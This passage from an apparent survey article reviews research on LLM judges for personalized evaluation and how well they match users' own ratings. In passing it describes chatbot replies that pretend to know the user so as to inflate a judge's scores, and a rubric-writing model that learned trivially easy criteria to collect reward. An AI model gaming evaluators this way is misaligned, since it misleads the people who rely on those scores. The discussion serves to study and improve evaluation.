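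The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts when the researchers presented the same definitions as a task of sorting requests into categories 1 and 2, with no mention of safety, so they weren't simply unable to follow the instructions. They also did about as well with no definition of safety as with the standard one. They seem to have relied mostly on the idea of safety they had learned in training.

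These findings conflict less with the two profile studies than they first appear to. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's judge also left most verdicts unchanged, with about 79% of the rescored conversations staying on the same side of the high-risk line. A rule that self-harm content is always safe contradicts what judges learn in training, whereas in the profile studies, a judge that already treats calorie restriction as dangerous for people with anorexia only needs to learn that the user has had it. Alloula and colleagues also told their judges to answer without explanation, while both profile studies had the judge analyze the user's circumstances before scoring.

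If this account is right, a profile should change a verdict more easily when it points to a familiar danger than when it shows that a familiar danger doesn't apply. The ChatGPT histories fit this prediction. After seeing the profiles, the judge rated 26% of the safe-looking conversations high-risk and cleared only about 9% of the high-risk ones. But this difference could also arise if the profiles contained more weaknesses than strengths, which is likely when they consist mostly of health problems that people brought to a chatbot.

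A judge may also miss the danger even when it sees the user's profile. Alloula and colleagues report that *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* found that safety judges such as Llama Guard often missed responses that were unsafe for the user in the profile. A developer therefore has to test the particular judge on cases where the profile should lower the score, cases where it should raise it, and cases where it should make no difference.

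## Giving the judge information about the user

A user's profile can change a judge's safety rating, but a changed verdict isn't necessarily one that the user would agree with. Much depends on the form the information takes. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how vaccines work. A developer could tell the judge about this person in several ways:

| Form | What the judge gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short persona | A few facts about the user | Nurse, 34, lives in Lisbon |
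| Stated preferences | What the user wants from a reply, sometimes with weights | Plain language (70%), brevity (30%) |
| Raw history | Past questions or conversations | Ten earlier questions, pasted into the prompt |
| Inferred rubric | Criteria that a model wrote after reading the history | "Uses an everyday comparison" |
| Fitted model | Nothing about the user; a small program adjusts the judge's answers afterwards | The program has learned that this rater seldom gives a 4 |

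### Short personas

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) reports an early test of the simplest form, in which judges were given a description of a real person and two responses, and asked which response that person had preferred or given. GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time on average across four datasets, compared with 50% for guessing.

GPT-4's score of 94.6% on a set of Reddit posts inflates that average. In that set, one response plainly stated something in the persona, so the task was closer to reading comprehension than to predicting a preference. GPT-4 scored 72.8% on people's choices between chatbot replies (a dataset called PRISM), 63.5% on survey answers and 59.1% on reactions to upsetting news articles. Without the Reddit posts, the average is 65.1%.

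Dong and colleagues blame what they call persona sparsity, meaning that the facts in a persona often have no bearing on the question. For example, it is hard to predict what someone likes to drink from the fact that they are a doctor. One of their checks supports this explanation: when GPT-4 saw only the least important feature of each PRISM persona, its accuracy was about 73%, the same as with the full persona. It was probably picking the reply that most people would prefer. On the survey questions, the full persona raised accuracy only from about 59% to 63%.

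People given the same facts did about as well as GPT-4. On 300 of the survey questions, the majority vote of three annotators matched the real person's answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. A stronger judge model would therefore probably not have helped much, because the personas left out information needed to predict the person's answers.

Dong and colleagues then asked the judge to report its certainty from 1 to 100 and counted anything from 80 up as high:

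| GPT-4 on | High certainty: accuracy | High certainty: share of cases | Lower certainty: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies (PRISM) | 90.8% | 12% | 70.3% |
| Survey answers | 80.4% | 16% | 60.2% |
| Reactions to news | 100% | under 1% (4 cases) | 58.8% |

So the judge's reported certainty was some guide to when it could answer correctly, though it was seldom high. Certainty was a less reliable guide for weaker models. GPT-3.5 reported high certainty on 97% of the survey questions and was right on 57% of those. Offering a tie option did not replace asking for certainty, because the models rarely chose it.

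High certainty doesn't always mean that the persona was informative. When the persona was cut to its least important feature, GPT-4 was still highly certain about 92 PRISM pairs and right on 88% of them, so many of these pairs must have been easy for anyone to judge. On the survey questions, the same cut reduced the highly certain cases from 480 to 10, so the certainty there came from the persona.

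### Stated preferences

A list of preferences saves the judge from having to guess what a nurse in Lisbon wants. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*, turn such a list into a score:

score = Σ wⱼgⱼ

Here gⱼ is the judge's grade, from 0 to 5, for how well the reply meets preference j, and wⱼ is how much the user cares about that preference. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a frightened patient gives empathy a weight of 0.7 and plain language 0.3. A warm reply full of jargon, graded 5 for empathy and 2 for plain language, scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1. A clear but cold reply, graded 2 and 5, scores 2.9. For a patient with the opposite weights, the warm reply scores 2.9 and the clear one 4.1.

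The same person can also want different things at different times. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a woman wants medical terminology while she studies for an exam and plain words when she has an emergency herself. A preference saved from one conversation may be wrong for the next, so someone has to decide which preferences apply. When three annotators marked which ones were relevant to a given user and task, they agreed only moderately (κ = 0.463).

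The wording of a preference also affects how a judge should apply it. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disliking one thing from accepting only one thing, which rules out everything else. A pasta recipe is fine for someone who dislikes seafood but not for someone who eats only raw food. The paper's judge, Claude Sonnet 4, therefore applies different standards of alignment to different types of preference.

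It gives three scores from 1 to 5, for awareness of the preference, alignment with it and the general quality of the answer. The awareness score is a questionable measure of what users want. It assumes that a chatbot that knows a preference will mention it, so a reply that just recommends a suitable restaurant could score lower than one that first says the chatbot remembers the user is a vegetarian. Keeping the scores separate at least lets a developer see when this happens.

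A chatbot that tries to personalize can also give a worse reply. Li and colleagues had 21 models ask simulated users about their preferences before answering questions from ten benchmarks. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29.0%), their replies matched the user's preferences less well than ordinary replies did. The users and their preferences were artificial, so this doesn't show how often real people would be disappointed, but it is a good reason for a judge not to give a chatbot credit just for trying to personalize.

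### Pasting in the history

Most users never write down their preferences, but many leave a long record of past questions. The obvious approach is to paste some of these questions into the judge's prompt. *Personalized RewardBench* tests this with 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points the user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that covered the points and another that avoided them, and the judge had to pick the one that covered them.

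To build the user's profile, a search program retrieved the ten most relevant items from that person's earlier questions. Adding these to the judges' input made them less accurate, on average, than giving them no profile. The researchers offer two reasons. Many of the judges were reward models trained to score a reply from the request alone, so the profile was unlike anything in their training. People also don't state in their old questions what they want from the answer to a new one.

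The second reason could lower the accuracy of even a judge that reads profiles well. Suppose the user's history is relevant to 30% of requests, and raises accuracy on those from 60% to 80%. On the other 70% it is irrelevant, but the judge uses it anyway, and accuracy drops from 70% to 60%. Overall accuracy then changes by 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1 percentage point.

The judges did better when another model read the user's history first. The researchers trained this model, which they call a planner, on other people's questions, histories and lists of the points they wanted in a response, so that it could predict the list for a new question. Judges that received the predicted list recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than they had without any information about the user.

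Training the judges themselves on user profiles was less successful. The researchers fine-tuned five kinds of personalized reward model, each built on a smaller and a larger version of Llama. Profiles raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with the larger version and lowered it in 10 of 15 with the smaller one. These comparisons aren't entirely clean, because two of the methods still received some context about the user in the "without profile" condition. The best results on lifestyle questions were:

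| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model, with profile | 70.5% |
| Best fine-tuned model, without profile | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without profile | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with the user's actual list | 99.1% |

The last row is the oracle, a judge that is given the user's actual criteria. It shows that a judge can apply personal criteria almost perfectly once it has them. The figure is slightly inflated because the same model wrote the replies from the same lists of criteria. It also isn't a realistic target for a judge that has only the user's history, because a person's past questions may not show what they want this time.

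### Criteria inferred from the history

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, also found that raw history was unreliable. They gave Qwen3-235B examples of a person's writing and had it score new texts from 1 to 5, expecting the person's own text to score higher than chatbot imitations. This worked reasonably well for Amazon reviews. For Reddit posts, the judge scored some generic texts above the person's own, and for news headlines its scores showed no clear pattern.

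Their alternative, PARL, has a model write a rubric for each person. The model first reads the person's history and proposes narrow criteria, such as "mentions how long the reviewer has owned the product". A judge then checks each criterion against the person's past texts and keeps only those that the texts consistently meet. A new text's score is the share of these criteria it meets.

This check removes quirks of a single text, but it lets through criteria that anybody would meet, such as "writes in full sentences". Qiu and colleagues therefore trained the rubric writer by reinforcement learning. The reward includes a term for how clearly the rubric separates the person's own text from the imitations:

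Γ = Π σ(κ(S − S′))

S is the score of the person's own text, and S′ is the score of one imitation. The function σ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the constant κ controls how sharply it does so. Because the reward multiplies these terms, a single imitation that scores higher than the real text lowers the whole reward.

A version trained without this term was rewarded whenever the person's own text scored well, and it learned to write criteria so easy that practically every Amazon review, even a generic one, met all of them.

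Below is the share of texts that met every criterion in the person's rubric, before and after training with the full reward:

| Task | Rubric writer | Person's own text | Best imitation | Generic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Untrained | 93.1% | 93.0% | 54.8% |
| | Trained | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
| Reddit posts | Untrained | 89.2% | 89.9% | 42.2% |
| | Trained | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
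| News headlines | Untrained | 80.4% | 81.6% | 65.6% |
| | Trained | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

Training made the rubrics much better at rejecting generic text, but they only narrowly separated real texts from the best imitations. Training also made the method usable for nearly everyone, whereas the untrained model produced a valid rubric for only 49% to 75% of people, depending on the task.

Qiu and colleagues treat a person's own writing as the right answer. That makes sense for a chatbot that drafts reviews in someone's name, but less sense for one that gives advice or explanations, because people don't necessarily want a chatbot to write the way they do. For example, someone who posts long stories on Reddit may still want a short answer about vaccines.

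### Fitting a model to one rater's scores

The remaining form leaves the user out of the prompt. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer nine questions about a conversation with a technical support chatbot. One was how satisfied the user would be, and the others covered qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the choice of citations. Most had answers from 1 to 4. The researchers recorded the probability GPT-3.5 gave to each possible answer.

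A small neural network then turns these probabilities into a prediction of one rater's answer. This is the calibration step. If x holds all the probabilities and a stands for the rater, the network computes

z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ₐ)x)

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ₐ)z₁)

p = softmax((V + Vₐ)z₂)

All raters share the weights W₁, W₂ and V, and the versions marked with an a are specific to one rater. The network's constant terms are omitted here. The softmax function makes the outputs add up to 1, so p gives the probability that this rater would choose each answer from 1 to 4. The predicted score is the average of the answers, weighted by these probabilities.

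Suppose the judge gives a 3 a probability of 0.2 and a 4 a probability of 0.8, for an expected score of 3.8. For a rater who seldom gives a 4, the network might change the probabilities to 0.1 for a 2, 0.7 for a 3 and 0.2 for a 4, which lowers the expected score to 3.1. The network can also learn what the rater cares about. If a rater is always dissatisfied when citations are missing, the network will predict lower satisfaction for that rater when the judge's answer about citations is that they are missing.

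The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 professional annotators gave to artificial conversations, about 31 each. Thirteen of the annotators then held 223 real conversations with the chatbots on assigned topics and rated their own conversations.

| Prediction of satisfaction | Typical error | Correlation with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own score | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| That score, adjusted for each rater | 0.784 | 0.211 |
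| All nine questions, same weights for everyone | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| All nine questions, rater's own weights | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| As above, plus the rater's own answers to the other eight questions | 0.289 | 0.717 |

GPT-3.5's own score was less accurate than always guessing the average rating, which would have given an error of 0.82. The full method roughly halved that error, and removing the personal weights worsened the results more than removing any other part of the training.

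The correlation, 0.350, is much less impressive. It is hard to reconcile with Hashemi and colleagues' estimate that their method explains about three quarters of the variation in the ratings, which would ordinarily mean a correlation of around 0.86. The network may have mostly learned how harsh each rater is, which would reduce the error a lot without helping it predict which of two conversations that rater would prefer.

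In the last row of the table, the network was also given the rater's own answers to the other eight questions, and it predicted their satisfaction fairly well. This suggests that the network could combine the qualities but the judge had rated them inaccurately. GPT-3.5's answers about redundancy, conciseness and efficiency barely correlated with people's. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better. The need for data is harder to avoid, because a user who has rated nothing has no personal weights.

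### Replies that only pretend to know the user

A judge deciding whether a reply suits someone can most easily check whether it sounds personal. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, tested how much a chatbot can gain just by sounding personal. They had Qwen3.5-27B answer 100 requests with no special instructions, then with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, and then with an instruction to be warm. The model received no information about any user.

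The model gpt-oss-120b then graded the replies. It scored their personalization without any description of the user, with a randomly chosen list of traits, and with a written persona:

| Instruction to the chatbot | General quality | Personalization, user not described | Personalization, list of traits | Personalization, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Write as if you know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
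| Be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |

(The stated scale runs from 1 to 10, so the 0.81 must include some zeros.)

When the judge had no information about the user, the pretense raised the score from 1.90 to 8.89, even though the same judge rated the replies worse overall. Giving the judge a description of the user prevented most of this increase. With the list of traits, pretending raised the score by 0.61 points, slightly less than warmth alone did. With the persona, the score more than doubled but stayed very low, so the judge detected that the replies didn't really fit the user.

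General quality also affects these scores. A much smaller Qwen model got personalization scores 16% to 30% lower than the larger one, though neither had any information about the users. A developer who compared the two might conclude that the larger model was better at adapting to people.

### A test in which ignoring the user earns nothing

Spohn and colleagues designed their benchmark so that neither trick works. They create artificial users whose prompts show a trait, such as enthusiasm, and randomly assign each trait a preferred style of reply. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive replies in one run and the opposite in another. The judge gets no information about the user and only scores how persuasive, casual or elaborate a reply is. An ordinary program then determines whether the user would like that style.

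In symbols, a lists the user's traits, C is the random table that links traits to styles, and the user's preferences are p = Ca. The reward for a reply is

r = Σ pⱼJⱼ

where Jⱼ is the judge's score for style j. The entries of C are positive or negative with equal chance, so they average zero. If the chatbot ignores the user, its reply doesn't depend on C, and each product pⱼJⱼ also averages zero. This holds however biased the judge is.

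Suppose the judge favors persuasive writing and therefore gives every reply an 8 on the 10-point scale. The score stays at 8 for the half of users who want persuasive replies, and the program flips it to 11 − 8 = 3 for the half who want the opposite. The average is 5.5, the midpoint of the scale, and it would be the same for any other starting score. When the researchers regraded their earlier replies with random flips, the ordinary, pretending and warm replies averaged 5.52, 5.42 and 5.48.

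A chatbot can beat the midpoint only by learning from users' past prompts what they want. The best main method, a classifier that predicts the user's strongest preference, won 1.79 comparisons for each one it lost to a chatbot that ignored the user. The ratio rose to 2.21 when the classifier saw four past prompts instead of two, and it was 2.88 when the true preference was supplied. Much of the remaining difficulty was therefore in inferring the preference from so little text.

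This design is unrealistic because actual enthusiastic people don't have randomly assigned tastes. The benchmark can therefore show that a chatbot learns from evidence, but not that real users would be happier with it. The division of labor is still worth copying, because a judge that only rates how persuasive a reply is has no opportunity to reward it for sounding personal.

### When people judge replies based on their own memories

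*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) compared judges with real users. Its 87 participants supplied questions they had recently asked ChatGPT, along with facts about themselves drawn from their past chats and recent lives. For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote two replies, one with nine of these facts in its prompt and one with none. The participants chose the reply they would rather receive.

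They didn't generally prefer the personal one:

| Instruction about memories | Preferred reply with memories | Preferred reply without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers had selected pairs where the memories made a large difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use of a chatbot's memory.

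The comparison with judges used the 291 pairs on which a participant had called one reply much better. Participants chose the reply with memories in 45.0% of these pairs. When given the memories, GPT-5.2 as a judge chose it in 67.2%, and the reward model Skywork in 81.1%. Without the memories, Skywork tended to choose the other reply. Both judges seem to have rewarded replies for each item from the memories that they mentioned. Malaviya and colleagues' model raters may have used the follow-up answers in the same way.

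None of this helped the judges predict what people wanted:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choose the reply without memories | 55.0% |
| Skywork, with memories | 52.9% |
| Skywork, without memories | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with memories | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2, with memories and a rubric | 59.6% |
| Rubric with learned weights | 72.8% |

The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a rubric with instructions to look for relevant use of memories and to penalize unsupported assumptions about the user. The rubric made little difference when GPT-5.2 had to weigh the criteria itself. For the last row, the researchers learned the weights from other participants' choices, using 12 features of each pair.

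Participants tended to prefer the reply with more headings and the longer reply, and these two features, which are unrelated to memory, had the largest weights. The next largest weights were for whether the memories were relevant to the question, whether the evidence justified the reply's assumptions about the user, and whether the reply assumed more than the question called for, which counted against it. Accuracy was 67.0% with only the features unrelated to memory and 62.5% with only the memory features.

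The improvement is also smaller than it looks. People generally preferred Gemini's replies without memories and Claude's with them. The published percentages imply that a rule based only on which chatbot wrote the replies would have been right about 64% of the time. But 72.8% accuracy may be near the limit. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they kept their strong preferences in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%).

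The learned weights are the same for every user, and the researchers tested them on people whose choices were not used in training. The method therefore learned something general about when people like a chatbot to bring up what it knows about them, rather than any one person's taste.

### From having the information to using it

Information about the user helped most when it gave the judge a criterion for the request at hand. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly perfect when given the user's actual list of criteria, and a predicted list still improved judgments where the user's raw history made them worse. Pitis and colleagues similarly found that a stated criterion helped a judge more than a description of the user's situation. Short personas added little because they seldom contained the relevant fact. A model fitted to one rater's scores can correct for that person's harshness, but only after they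 have rated a few dozen conversations.

To use a fact about the user, a judge has to decide whether it matters for the request, work out what it implies, and weigh that against everything else in the reply. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives the example of a user who once asked for explanations tailored to their profession and now wants a general overview of a topic. A judge given the user's profession can easily, and wrongly, mark down a reply that ignores it, even though the user asked for a general overview.

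It is sensible to split the judging into two model calls. The first reads the profile and the request, without the replies, and lists the few criteria that follow from them, or reports that nothing in the profile is relevant. The second grades the replies on those criteria and on general quality. Because it never sees the profile, it is less able to reward a reply just for repeating it. The first call can still infer the wrong criteria, and the second will then grade the replies on criteria that don't match what the user wanted.

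## Testing judges against the users themselves

To find out whether a judge has understood a particular user, researchers have to ask that user, and they seldom do. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 papers on personalization from ACL 2025, a large conference on language technology. Eighteen of the papers used model judges, but only ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable. Just two had people use the personalized system and rate it themselves.

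### MyScholarQA with simulated users

Balepur and colleagues built a research assistant called MyScholarQA and tested it with simulated users and then real ones. The assistant reads papers a researcher has picked and writes a profile of that person's knowledge, methods, opinions, writing style and audience. When the researcher asks a question, it proposes actions to tailor the answer, such as adding a section on metrics. The researcher can edit the profile and choose among the actions. The assistant then searches for papers and writes a report that answers the question and carries out the chosen actions.

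To simulate users, the team paired questions from an existing benchmark with sets of computer science papers, each set sharing a first author. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, rated 97.1% of the profiles' statements as fitting the papers they cited, and it chose the personalized actions over generic ones more than 91% of the time. MyScholarQA's reports beat those of five other research tools on three of five measures. The judge seemed reliable, since one of the researchers graded samples by hand and agreed with its yes-or-no verdicts 82% to 97% of the time.

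In a pilot, five real users liked about 60% of both the personalized and the generic actions. This result was less favorable than the judge's, but the judge had compared which set of actions better suited the profile. An action can suit a user's profile without helping with the question they asked.

### Nine faults that users reported

The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists who regularly used such tools. Each brought five papers and three questions, and spent 90 minutes using MyScholarQA while thinking aloud. They made 1,044 judgments in all and were satisfied 73% of the time. One of the researchers read every judgment and labeled the reasons for dissatisfaction, and another checked 60 of them and agreed with 90% of the labels. Nine faults were common:

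| Output | Fault | Share of complaints about that output |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Gets the terms or details of the user's field wrong | 27.6% |
| | Applies to all of the user's work something true of only part of it | 17.9% |
| | Presents a convention of the whole field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| | Draws a contrast that misdescribes the user | 12.2% |
| Actions | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
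| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
| | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| | Ignores part of a chosen action | 22.8% |

Balepur and colleagues describe all nine as invisible to their metrics. This is slightly overstated, because one metric did check whether the report had carried out each action. But the reports scored 83.2% on that metric, and a developer could not have told from the other scores that users found the reports vague.

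Some of the rarer complaints would be very hard to discover without asking users. They rejected some actions because they didn't trust the tool to carry them out, and some accurate statements in their profiles because they didn't care about the part of their work those statements described.

### Could a judge have predicted the complaints?

The researchers next tested whether a judge could find these faults when told what to look for. For every output that a user disliked, they added two that the same user liked, one chosen at random and one as close as possible in style to the disliked output. Four judges predicted whether the user was satisfied with each output. Their prompts included the context the user had seen, such as the papers or the chosen actions, a definition of the fault, and six graded examples.

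With two liked outputs for every disliked one, a program that always answers "satisfied" is right 66.7% of the time. None of the four judges did significantly better than this on any of the nine faults.

Changing the prompt didn't help. The judges still failed to beat the baseline whether the prompt included three examples or none, which fits the weak effect of graded examples in other tests. They also failed when the researchers dropped the definitions and asked only whether the user would be satisfied.

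This does not prove that the judges could not identify what users wanted, because the tests were small. The published percentages imply only 18 to 43 complaints per fault, so each test had between 54 and 129 outputs. On 54 outputs, a judge that was right 75% of the time would not be clearly better than the baseline.

Accuracy can also understate how useful a judge is. Suppose users disliked 100 outputs and liked 200, and a judge flags 60 of the disliked ones and 60 of the liked ones. It classifies 60 + 140 = 200 of the 300 correctly, the same number as the program that never flags anything. But its kappa is 0.29, while the program's is 0. Such a judge couldn't replace users, but it could help a developer decide which outputs to show them first.

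Balepur and colleagues caution that they studied only one tool in one field, and that another prompt or judge might do better. They also suggest that a reward model trained on enough real users' ratings might succeed where ready-made judges failed.

### Users who disagree about privacy

MyScholarQA's judges had to predict one person's satisfaction at a time. A judge might still be useful if it could predict the average opinion of many users. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (*User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, 2025) tested this with 90 scenarios involving private information, such as replying to an email or summarizing a meeting. GPT-5 wrote one response for each scenario, and 94 people in the United States rated the responses, with at least five people rating each one. The raters answered three questions about helpfulness and four about privacy, including whether the response respected their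 own privacy preferences. Five models each answered the same questions five times.

People mostly liked the responses, rating 87% as helpful, but they often disagreed about particular ones. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 among the people and 0.78 among the five models. Each model also agreed closely with itself across runs, with alphas from 0.88 to 0.98. The models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings as follows:

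| Judge | Helpfulness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Mistral | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| All five together | 0.33 | 0.59 |

People's disagreement puts a limit on these correlations, because an average of five ratings is itself noisy. If one person's rating has reliability r, the average of k people's ratings has reliability

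kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.36 and k = 5, this is 1.8 / 2.44, or about 0.74. A judge that perfectly predicted the average rating of a very large group would then have a correlation of about √0.74 = 0.86 with the average of five. This estimate is rough because it applies one alpha to all the questions, but it suggests that noise alone doesn't explain a correlation of 0.34. Another likely cause is that people found nearly all the responses helpful, which left few differences for a judge to predict.

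The judges made some errors that were not matters of taste. In one scenario, Emily asks John for job-hunting tips, and GPT-5's reply on John's behalf is about their friend Alex's upcoming interview. Four of the five people who rated the reply noticed that it didn't answer Emily, but all five judge models called it helpful in all 25 runs.

Other cases had no single right answer. When GPT-5 put a temporary password in an email, two people thought this was acceptable and the others did not. A single score cannot match both views, and Wu and colleagues suggest that judges should predict the range of users' ratings instead. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) surveyed 677 people and tested 13 models. It found the models promising as judges of privacy, but similarly warns that capturing a general idea of privacy is quite different from representing individual opinions.

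The people in Wu and colleagues' study rated invented situations, not their own emails. They could speak for their own privacy preferences, but they had to imagine having John's or Emily's problem.

### Why judges match observers more easily

Judges look better when they are compared with outside observers rather than the users themselves. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, the two judges of user satisfaction matched the annotators more often than the annotators matched each other. Ties account for part of the disagreement. Annotators called a tie in 22% of their ratings, while one judge called a tie on 0.6% of pairs and the other on 7.4%. Without ties, the judges matched the annotators 76.3% of the time, compared with 65.1% agreement among the annotators. When the two judges chose the same system, they matched the annotators 83.2% of the time.

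But this study had no real users. A language model played each customer with an assigned personality, such as "disagreeable". For disagreeable customers, the judges preferred a system that knew nothing about the customer's personality to one that did, by 68% to 32%, mostly because two of the three models responded to hostility with hostility. That preference seems sensible, but the judges and the annotators were both guessing at the customer's opinion from the same transcript, which probably makes it easier for them to agree.

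*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) found even closer agreement, with model judges' scores correlating very highly with those of human evaluators. Such results tempt researchers to use ratings from model judges or crowd workers in place of users' own. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) points out that this practice assumes a written log preserves enough of the user's experience for an outsider to rate it reliably.

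Participants' own ratings are harder to predict. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who then filled in surveys about how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well it went. Four models scored each conversation from 0 to 10, using either the recording or the transcript. The best correlation with the participants' ratings was 0.32.

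The judges did well only when one conversation was much more successful than the other. When they compared the 91 most successful conversations with the 35 least successful, the best judge ranked 94.3% of the pairs correctly. Choosing the longer transcript was right for 83.2%, presumably because people who enjoy talking to each other keep going. On ordinary pairs, the best judge was right 66.4% of the time, and choosing the longer transcript was right 61.3% of the time.

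These were conversations between people, and the judges were fairly small open models, so the numbers may not carry over to strong judges of chatbots. But *Evaluating Speech-to-Text x LLM x Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (2025) reports a similar result for AI-run interviews. Most of a judge's scores correlated with users' satisfaction at less than 0.11, even though the scores correlated strongly with one another.

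In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers of an airline or a shop, talked to an AI agent and rated the conversation. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations more generously than they did, overestimating the overall score by 18% of the scale and how human the agent seemed by 55%.

### The missing comparison with other people

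These results don't show that models are worse than people at judging someone else's conversation. The outside readers in Svikhnushina and Pu's study also reached a correlation of only 0.32 with users' own ratings. The match with Züfle and colleagues' best judge is a coincidence, since the two studies used different conversations, but the low correlation suggests that the task is hard for anyone who wasn't there. Balepur and colleagues didn't ask anyone else to predict the 21 users' complaints, so we don't know whether other researchers would have beaten the baseline.

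In their other experiment, Züfle and colleagues collected 200 phone-style conversations in which a person booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent. Observers compared the calls and judged which agent had handled the task better. An individual observer matched the majority of the others 84.2% of the time. The best model judge did so 64.7% of the time, about the same as always picking the shorter call (65.0%). The judges missed things that other people could hear or read, so feelings that didn't show in the conversation can't fully explain why the judges also did poorly at matching participants' own ratings.

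A better test would have the user, several observers and the judge rate the same conversations. If the observers correctly predict the user's choice 80% of the time and the judge 66%, the judge is missing something visible in the conversation that a better model or rubric might catch. If both score 66%, the missing information is probably something only the user knows, and the developer has to ask the user for it.

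Models can learn some of what users want from users' behavior. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used 909 conversations about math tutoring and document writing that the users had rated. Models trained to simulate users rated each turn, and the average of these ratings tracked the users' own ratings better than the average from models that had only a prompt, at every model size tested. The result supports Balepur and colleagues' suggestion that training on real users could succeed where prompting fails.

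### When users rate what they expected

Things other than the reply can affect a user's rating, so a judge that disagrees with the user isn't always wrong. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. Participants first read a web page that described their model either accurately or as a stronger or weaker model than it was. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5. They then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

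The descriptions changed what people expected. Before starting, people with an oversold model expected an intelligence of 5.46 out of 7 on average, and people with an undersold model expected 4.79. After the three tasks, both groups had more realistic views, but a gap remained. The descriptions had no significant effect on the quality of people's work, which depended on the model they actually used.

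Morabito and colleagues also asked what made people's opinions change between the two surveys. They measured each effect in standard deviations, for two different opinion scales:

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence at working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

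The effects of quality were too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers conclude that users' ratings measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model.

This goes further than the evidence, because the table shows changes in ratings, not the ratings themselves. Two people could both give a model a 5 after using it, but if one had expected a 6 and the other a 4, their opinions would have changed by −1 and +1. Such changes depend on whether the model met expectations, and they don't show how well the final ratings would separate a good model from a bad one.

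The measure of quality was also noisy. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated with human raters' at only 0.301, about as well as the raters' correlated with each other (0.298). The scores were good enough to tell stronger models from weaker ones, but the noise could easily have hidden a modest link between quality and opinion.

Two people can use the same model and rate it differently because they read different descriptions of it. This matters to anyone who tests judges against users' own ratings. If a developer announces a major upgrade and satisfaction rises the next day, part of the rise may come from the announcement, and a judge that scores the responses no higher than before could be right.

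Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring users' expectations along with their ratings. Chatbot Arena's blind voting should remove much of the problem, although a regular visitor may recognize a model by its style.

### What users can settle and what they can't

A user's word should count most on questions about the user, such as whether the reply answered what they meant to ask, whether it was pleasant to read, and whether they mind a chatbot putting their children's names in an email. If a researcher says that a profile misses what they care about in their own work, a judge should not overrule them, even if it has read all five papers.

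Users are a less reliable source on their own future behavior. *PrivacySIM* (2026) found that people's stated attitudes to privacy were not always the best predictor of what they did. Their choices can also be hard to interpret. One of MyScholarQA's users skipped complicated actions until the tool had handled the basics well, so those early choices reflected doubts about the tool as well as what the user wanted. Others saw no highlighted text for an action and assumed that no relevant research existed. The tool may have failed to find or mark it, in which case their ratings of that report, though sincere, would have been partly based on a mistake.

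Users also can't always tell whether a reply is correct, safe or good for them. For instance, answering a chatbot's clarifying questions made people more satisfied but also more likely to accept a faulty reply. Emotional support is especially difficult to judge because a reply can comfort someone while encouraging a one-sided view of a conflict.

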